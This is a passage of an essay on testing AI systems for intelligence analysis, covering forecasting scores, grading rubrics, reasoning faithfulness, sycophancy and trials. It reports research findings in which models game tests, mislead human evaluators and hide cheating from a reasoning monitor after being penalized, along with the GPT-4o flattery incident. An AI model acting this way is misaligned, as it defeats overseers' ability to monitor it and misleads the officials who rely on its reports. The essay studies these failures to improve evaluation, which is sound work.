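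Some tests come closer to intelligence work. NSPDI's *Testing Time*, from the University of Virginia, examined how well 13 models reasoned about data that changes over time and found that many struggled with the order of events. Analysts need this skill, among others, but the study did not test whole estimates. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, treat forecasts as one of three things analysts produce, alongside judgments and insights.

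Agencies could run a more direct test. They sometimes learn years later, from a defector or a captured archive, whether an estimate of a hidden fact was right. An agency could ask an AI system hundreds of questions about such facts now, seal the answers, and score each one if the truth emerges. The secrets that come out would resemble the treaty question much more closely than share prices do, though they would not be a random sample of all secrets.

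### Does the system work the same way on both?

Changes that should not matter can affect an AI system's accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models forecast worse when the researcher asked for the forecast as a story, even with the same news articles.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a military forecasting test. The AI system receives 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation results, and estimates the chance that one state achieves decisive success against another. The states are China and Taiwan in one version, Turkey and Cyprus in another, and unnamed in a third, but the data are identical. If the estimate changes with the names, something outside the data is affecting it. This could be bias or relevant knowledge about Taiwan, and the size of the change would not show which.

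A system may also be able to recognize which questions will be scored. Tournament questions have deadlines and detailed rules for deciding the answer, while a question about a president's private intentions has neither. Training on known outcomes can correct a system's mistakes only on questions that have outcomes. On other questions, the system may have learned to give answers that people find convincing. An agency could test for this by rewriting checkable questions in the loose style of an ordinary request and seeing whether accuracy falls.

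### Rare and distant events

Forecasters gain little in average score by foreseeing the rare events that governments often worry about most. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% to every other question has a Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster with no special insight into the rare events but some skill on the 50% questions scores about 0.10. A government afraid of a surprise attack might well prefer the first forecaster, despite the worse score.

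A record of long-range forecasts may describe a system the agency no longer uses, because an agency will probably replace its system several times before a five-year forecast resolves. Backtesting does not easily solve this problem, because it would require a model whose knowledge ends five years ago, and that model would be much weaker than a current one.

### When the answer key is wrong

As AI systems improve, more of their apparent mistakes turn out to be mistakes in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers proved right in every such case.

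In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six other physics tests. On one test, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61% to 87% after the physicists corrected 29 of the 50 questions or their answers and removed one. On three tests drawn from public sources, only four of the 152 apparent errors they examined were actual mistakes by the model. In one case, the grading software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

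The corrected scores may be slightly too high. On four of the six tests, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched an error in the answer key.

The answer keys for forecasting tests also contain errors. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% when an AI search tool decides the outcomes. If 2% of outcomes were recorded wrongly, the errors would worsen the Brier score of a forecaster who was always right and always 99% confident by about 0.02. That is larger than the 0.017 lead superforecasters still had over the best model in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a Forecasting Research Institute update from earlier in 2026.

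An intelligence agency may have nothing better than its own current opinion to grade an AI system's answers against. In late 2002, a grader who relied on the view of most US agencies would have marked a system wrong for correctly concluding that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for rockets. Unless the evidence is conclusive, a grader should record an answer that contradicts the agency's view as disputed and return to it later.

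## Judging AI by its reasoning

The ambassador may never learn whether the president of Country X was planning to break the treaty, but can read the AI system's argument immediately. Suppose the system puts the chance of a planned breach at 80%, citing reports from two diplomats and an unexplained rise in the defense budget. A tradecraft grader could grade this report much the way ODNI's graders grade an analyst's, by checking its sources, assumptions and alternatives.

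Nobody has shown that reports graded highly for their reasoning contain more accurate estimates, even when people write the reports. When an AI system writes the report, the argument may also have little to do with how the system arrived at its estimate.

### Rubrics and AI graders

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), by a senior intelligence analyst in the US government, describes what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of ICD 203's nine standards. To separate information from judgment, the tool would have to cite its sources, mark direct quotations and describe facts before interpreting them. For example, if a surveillance team saw a suspected spy run stop lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report those facts before suggesting that he was trying to lose the team, and it should cite a source on how people evade surveillance.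 To meet the standard on alternatives, the tool would have to offer a plausible rival explanation and say why it was weaker.

AI developers already use similar checklists, known as rubrics. The instructions in *ARGORA* (2026) tell a model to score a statement between 0 and 1 for relevance, evidence and logic, with low marks for circular arguments. *IntelliProof* (2025) describes software that rates how well a writer's documents support each claim in an essay. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a test of AI search systems. The organizers check each sentence of an answer against the document it cites, and compare the software's results with people's judgments. These checks should catch an invented citation, but they would pass a report that accurately quoted Curveball's false claims.

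AI graders often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and human experts choose the better of two chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. In 2025 OpenAI asked 262 physicians to write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. An AI grader that applied the criteria matched the physicians' verdicts about as closely as other physicians did.

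The accuracy of AI grading varies a lot by criterion. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) tested four models much weaker than the leading ones on student cybersecurity reports. The models gave the correct mark 86 to 97% of the time on a criterion about disabling a phishing site, but only 69 to 71% of the time on one about incident reports.

An agency can cheaply run an AI grader many times, but averaging the results removes only random errors, and three copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reduces this problem by using three different models to review records of AI tests (NIST, 2025). Each model gives a score, a confidence level from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the messages that justify the score, so a person can look up those messages.

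The choice of test reports can also make an AI grader look better than it is. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) used real reports from security teams that monitor factories, buildings and computer networks, along with ten artificial ones. A language model wrote the artificial reports and a language model scored them. The researchers then discarded those with low scores and chose the final ten by hand. A grader built on a similar model could easily look better on the artificial reports than on ones written by analysts.

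Experts have judged AI less favorably when the question resembles an intelligence estimate. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) asks models to draft threat reports and judges the drafts partly by human experts' criteria. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes a test that covered sorting reports, researching them and drafting. The survey says no model wrote reports of acceptable quality when it had to work out who was behind a complex attack. The attacker's identity, like a president's plans for a treaty, is a fact that already exists but is hidden from the analyst.

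### Rewarding correct steps

Developers can also use grades to train a system. Outcome-based training rewards a correct final answer, while process-based training rewards each correct step. A system that makes two mistakes that cancel out would get full reward under the first method but not the second.

In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school math problems to compare rewarding a model for its final answers alone with rewarding it for each correct reasoning step. Both methods produced about the same share of correct answers, but rewarding answers alone led to more faulty reasoning. In the team's best results, 3.4% of solutions with the right answer contained a reasoning error, down from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

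A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI turned to harder problems. They trained one grading model on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps and another on final answers only. Each grader then picked the attempt it rated highest out of 1,860 at each problem. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other.

But step-by-step grading did not become the standard way to train reasoning models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it said it had tried the method and dropped it because it was hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and because models learned to exploit the AI grader. DeepSeek got strong results by basing rewards mainly on whether the answer was correct. Later that year it went back to grading reasoning, this time in mathematical proofs, and used a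 second grader to check that the faults the first one reported were real.

These experiments are encouraging for mathematics, where a competent person can tell whether a step is right. In intelligence analysis, a step might be the judgment that Country X's troop movements are probably not its annual exercise. The person labeling that step may have no more information than the system had, so the label would record whether the step sounds reasonable. A system trained on thousands of such labels would learn to write reasonable-sounding steps, much as analysts can learn to include a paragraph about assumptions.

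### Does the stated reasoning show why the system answered as it did?

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this text faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. Grading tradecraft reveals much more about a system if its written reasoning is faithful. An ambassador who knows that the 80% estimate depends on two diplomats can ask how they know. If the estimate really depends on how the ambassador worded the question, checking up on the diplomats won't reveal the problem.

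Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something that should not affect a model's answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A", or told them which answer the user favored. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their new answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the real influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which another team cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. How much the reasoning mattered depended on both the task and the model.

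In the best-known measurement from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Claude's explanations that omitted the hint were also longer on average than those that mentioned it.

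An agency could run the same test on Country X. It could ask a system 200 yes-or-no questions, then ask them again after adding that the ambassador hopes to keep the embassy open. If 40 answers change to suit the ambassador, and the system mentions that hope in its reasoning for ten of them, it has disclosed the influence 25% of the time. The reports for the other 30 might still cite real sources and get excellent grades.

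Models can be unfaithful even without a planted hint, but newer ones are unfaithful far less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* looked for contradictions on ordinary questions, such as answering yes to both "Is A bigger than B?" and "Is A smaller than B?" with a separate justification for each. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model failed to mention most of the hints in Anthropic's test, so a low rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on another.

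The evaluation group METR argued in 2025 that a model's reasoning can be very informative even when it fails the hint test. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but if using the hint takes several steps of work, those steps almost always appear in the text. Reading the reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting a complicated plot than for detecting a customer's influence on intelligence analysis, because a model doesn't need to work through any steps to be swayed by the customer's preferences.

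*Lie to Me* also reviews evidence that models trained to reason at length give substantially more faithful accounts of their reasoning than other models do, although the study it cites tested only hints about what the user thought. A model can describe its steps accurately and still leave out a key factor, and model families differ sharply in how often this happens. An agency therefore can't rely on a faithfulness figure measured on someone else's system or on last year's version of its own.

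The customer may not see the reasoning at all. Another study that *Lie to Me* cites found that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about this gap. A grader who reads only the finished report on the treaty could miss an influence that the system had written down in its reasoning.

Training can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor the reasoning of another that was learning to write code. The monitor caught 95% of the cases in which the coding model cheated on its tests, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalized the coding model for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. An agency that wants to use a system's reasoning as evidence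 should therefore be careful about rewarding reasoning that looks good.

### Human analysts also write their reasons afterward

People's explanations of their own choices are not very faithful either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. Turpin's models did something similar with the answer "A".

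Intelligence reports leave out even more, because analysts usually write them after making up their minds, and then editors and other agencies revise them. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that finished reports usually omit the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. It suggests that AI tools could record each step. That would be an improvement if software logged which searches the system ran and which documents it opened, but the system's own explanations of its motives would be less trustworthy.

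Customers can question a human analyst whose habits they have known for years, and they have a rough idea of what sways people. This gives them some protection that they lack with AI. But an agency can rerun an AI system with one detail changed, such as what the ambassador wants, which it can't do with an analyst who already knows that detail.

### Why a proof is different

A reader can also judge an argument on its merits, regardless of its source. This can work perfectly in mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a table of other numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported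 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules.

Nobody needs to know why the AI systems chose those steps. A proof that Lean accepts is valid even if the system found it by luck or wrote a misleading account of its search. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the theorem they care about, but that is a much smaller job than checking the proof.

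An intelligence judgment has no such checker, for three reasons. First, its premises are uncertain. A logically perfect argument from Curveball's reports would still have led to the false conclusion that biological weapons plants existed. Second, its steps are probabilistic, and there is no rule for how much a rise in the defense budget should add to the chance of a broken treaty. Third, and most important, a new fact can overturn an estimate without showing that anything in it was false, whereas a valid proof stays valid when a true premise is added. A report could cite two honest diplomats and reason carefully from what they said, but the 80% estimate would still be far too high if the report left out a third diplomat who had seen the president order his staff to comply.

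Software can confirm a report's quotations and dates and flag inconsistent probabilities, such as a higher chance of a coup within three months than within six. An AI system whose reports fail these checks deserves less trust, but passing them doesn't show that its judgments are correct, for example about whether a president plans to break a treaty.

### Good writing can hide bad reasoning

Without a checker, a reader has to do the grading, and readers can be fooled. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models before and after training on human feedback, giving people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. On questions about long passages, the training did not make the answers more accurate, but evaluators accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often afterward. The models had learned to argue better for wrong answers, partly by selecting or inventing evidence.

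AI graders have had similar weaknesses. When Zheng and colleagues padded answers with reworded repetitions, two of the three AI graders they tested were fooled 91% of the time, while the third, GPT-4, was fooled only 9% of the time. Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024) added fake references to answers, which changed some AI graders' preferences. Today's graders may resist these tricks, but the systems they grade also write better now, so old results are a poor guide to how easily current systems can fool current graders.

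### What intelligence agencies are doing

IARPA, the research arm of ODNI, has worked on this problem for several years. In 2021 it asked researchers how to measure the quality of reasoning when the truth "is not known and may never be known", and how to distinguish good reasoning from good writing. It was less interested in invented puzzles that include all the relevant information, like those the graders in London and Melbourne had used.

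IARPA's REASON program followed in 2023. IARPA's *REASON* compares the planned software to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. It would comment on an analyst's draft but would not write the report. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites Curveball as an example of the failures the program should help prevent, and announces nearly four years of development with no guarantee of success.

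The most useful part of the design is a test of what a report leaves out. IARPA told prospective bidders that the software would get a draft and an archive with at least 25 years of output from 20 or more news outlets. It would list up to eight pieces of evidence that the draft had missed, and lose marks for repetition. Testers would write the answer key by hand, but add to it if the software found better evidence. This test directly addresses the case of the third diplomat, and it works whether or not the draft's stated reasoning is faithful. It would have helped with Curveball only if officials' doubts about him had been in documents that the software could search.

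In a final exam, people would use the software while writing reports, and raters would score the results on six of the ICD 203 standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. IARPA told bidders that the software must distinguish well-reasoned text from text that is merely well written or persuasive, and the raters would have to do the same. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army, IARPA release REASON BAA*, the program defines reasoning as the "stated justification for the judgment", so the exam could show that reports were better argued without showing that their conclusions were more often true.

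Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards" (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Using the same model to draft and check analysis would be risky. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models tended to score their own summaries above other writers' even when people thought them equally good.

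An analyst who asks an AI system to read more documents than any person could is delegating work, as customers do in Martin's account of intelligence, and is similarly ill-placed to check the result. In June 2026 the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence, published several articles on how technology is changing analysis. Schlickenmaier wants new investments and policies to speed up the change. Edmondson is more worried, and argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or hold back from a conclusion, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. If he is right, tradecraft grades could stay high even as this happens, because a clear report written in a hurry may still meet most of the standards.

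McMahon thinks that ICD 203 should be updated for AI and that the human analyst must remain responsible for the assessment. He also cites a federal principle that an AI system's explanation should correctly describe how the system produced its output, which current systems cannot guarantee.

The CIA could test its checking tool before relying on it. Staff could take sound reports and plant one serious fault in half of them, such as a key source who has already failed a credibility check. They could then prepare a plain and a polished version of every report, with the same facts and arguments in each. A good checker would mark down the reports with the planted fault and give both versions of each report the same score.

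## Judging AI by user approval or by better decisions

An AI report on Country X could pass every check of its sources and logic and still not help the ambassador. An agency can measure approval by asking the ambassador whether the report helped, or measure benefit by comparing decisions that officials make with and without the system. AI companies collect data on user approval on an enormous scale and use it to train and judge their models.

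### How training on ratings works

A language model first learns to predict text, and then to imitate good answers to sample requests. Many developers add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the answer they prefer from each of many pairs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly more often.

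Training on raters' preferences makes a model more accurate if raters usually prefer correct answers. But if raters also like being told they are right, the reward model learns that preference too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias can grow. In the paper's idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 100%, where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer pushes toward high rewards.

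Suppose the ambassador wrongly believes that a coup is impossible, and an untrained model agrees with him 30% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeable answer to the corrective one 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. In the simplest case, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The model then agrees 39% of the time if β is 1, and 76% of the time if β is 5. If the untrained model never agreed with the mistake, training would have no tendency to amplify. Shapira and his colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

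### Agreeable answers

AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

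The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. The only warning came from some expert testers, who thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it anyway because of the users' reaction.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them 51% of the time. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that challenged them. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and were more inclined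 to use it again. The experiment had no neutral model for comparison, so the challenging model may have been rated lower partly because it annoyed people.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar preference among real users of Anthropic's Claude, who gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the researchers had flagged as potentially disempowering.

Human ratings may contribute less to sycophancy than many researchers have assumed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before training on preferences, the models were already about as sycophantic as they were at the end. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

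Raters also differ in how much they favor agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three collections of human ratings and found only a weak overall preference for such answers, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while raters recruited in five countries for another project slightly favored the less agreeable one.

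A developer could therefore reduce sycophancy by choosing raters and training text more carefully. But an agency that judges a finished system by user approval is likely to miss any sycophancy that remains, whatever its source, because users who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it as a fault.

### Convincing answers

Users may also approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this not only with the questions about long passages but also with programming:

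| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct programs barely changed either. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because they had seen people usually check code with a few simple tests. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but were wrong. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes.

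When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers fooled people far less often. This suggests that the ratings, not the training method, caused the problem. The models were small by today's standards. The evaluators also had little time, but the same may be true of a busy ambassador.

Current systems are much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's minds about British policies in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

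The AI systems seem to have won by giving more information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied.

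A reader's conviction is poor evidence that an AI system is right. An agency could test this by having the system argue to half its readers that a country's president will break a treaty, and to the other half that he will keep it. If both groups are convinced, their conviction does not indicate whether the system is accurate.

The participants were online volunteers, and officials who specialize in a subject may be harder to persuade. The AI systems' lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Their effect on opinion also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but that decline would do little to help an official who has to decide this week whether to evacuate an embassy.

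### How far the parallel with politicization holds

A sycophantic model resembles the analyst who always told the ambassador that a coup was unlikely. Kent's worry about analysts who grow too close to their customers also applies to AI. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, across 14 models, that putting a profile of the user just before the question made the models 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they should have objected. An agency can get some of the benefits of both closeness and distance by asking an AI system each question with and without the ambassador's profile.

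A politicized estimate usually favors one policy, and all its readers see the same text, so officials who oppose the policy can object. A sycophantic AI system, by contrast, can agree with both an ambassador who wants to stay and a deputy who wants to leave. Neither has any reason to complain, and both may arrive at their next meeting more certain of their views.

Analysts also tend to notice when they are being pressured, and they can go to an ombudsman, talk to a reporter or resign. When training makes a model more agreeable, someone has to test for the change, and OpenAI's release process had no such test in April 2025.

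### Comparing decisions made with and without AI

In a randomized trial, the organizers choose by chance which people or decisions get the AI's help, then compare results with and without it. If the trial is large enough, the two groups will be similar in skill, difficulty of cases and everything else, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the AI. That difference estimates the value of the system's information as people use it, without anyone having to check the system's reasoning or ask whether users liked it.

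Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. One assistant was designed to advise as well as a superforecaster, and another was designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both improved accuracy by 24 to 28% over a control group, whose weaker model gave no specific forecasting advice. A tradecraft grader would probably have failed the overconfident assistant, even though it improved people's forecasts. Six questions are too few to rank the two assistants, because excluding one unusual question changes the improvement to 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the overconfident one.

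More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. Medicine has better evidence on decisions, because clinics make thousands of similar ones and see many of the results within weeks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians working on test cases were right 70.8% of the time on their own and 82.6% with AI. They corrected mistakes with the AI's help nearly five times as often as they made new ones because of it.

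Benefits for real patients have been harder to find. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. They assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the AI could also use it to treat patients in the comparison group.

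Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers instead estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, though the true effect could plausibly have been anything from 13 fewer to one more. Experts who read the records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans clearly higher with the AI, so a trial that measured only these ratings would have looked like a success.

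An earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network of clinics had a similar result. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI, according to OpenAI, which helped run the study. The study's paper, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing.

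*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of judging the same AI advice. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a plan for each patient, then revised it after reading an AI system's comments. A physician examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. The AI therefore never affected anyone's care, so the study could not measure whether it improved patients' health.

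The health workers overwhelmingly found the AI's advice helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

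### Where trials work and where they fail

Intelligence and security agencies could run trials on some of their decisions, such as which shipping containers to search or which tips to follow up first. An agency could give half its inspectors an AI system's ranking of containers, have every inspector search the same number, and compare how much contraband each group found. If the inspectors with the ranking found much more, the agency could reasonably use the system even if nobody understood how it worked. No intelligence agency seems to have published such a trial.

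Embassy evacuations are much harder to test. Suppose an AI system forecasts as well as the well-informed service in Country X, which cut the expected loss from 8 to 4.4. Because losses vary so much from case to case, a trial would need about 210 six-month periods with the system and 210 without to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large benefit. With 20 embassies in similarly unstable countries, that would take more than ten years, and the agency would have replaced the system long before then.

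Organizers can get an answer sooner by measuring an outcome that happens earlier or more often, but that outcome may matter less. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this tradeoff in medicine, where death rates matter a great deal but depend on many things besides the AI. In Kenya, detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients.

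A government can't run a trial on a single decision, such as whether to go to war. It could test an AI system on many smaller decisions, but would then have to assume that the decision about war is similar enough for the results to apply. Relying on the system's forecasting record requires much the same assumption.

Some harms appear only when a great many people use a system. Suppose a flattering model pushed one user in a million into a crisis each week. A one-week test on 10,000 users would almost certainly miss this. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same rate would affect about 500 people a week.

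Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who keep relying on AI may lose some of their own skills, which a three-month trial would probably not detect. An intelligence agency could introduce a system one office at a time, in random order, and leave a few offices without it for years. This would help reveal both lost skills and mistakes that every office using the system makes at once. It could still miss harm that also reaches the comparison offices, for example if plotters everywhere learn what the system looks for and change their plans.
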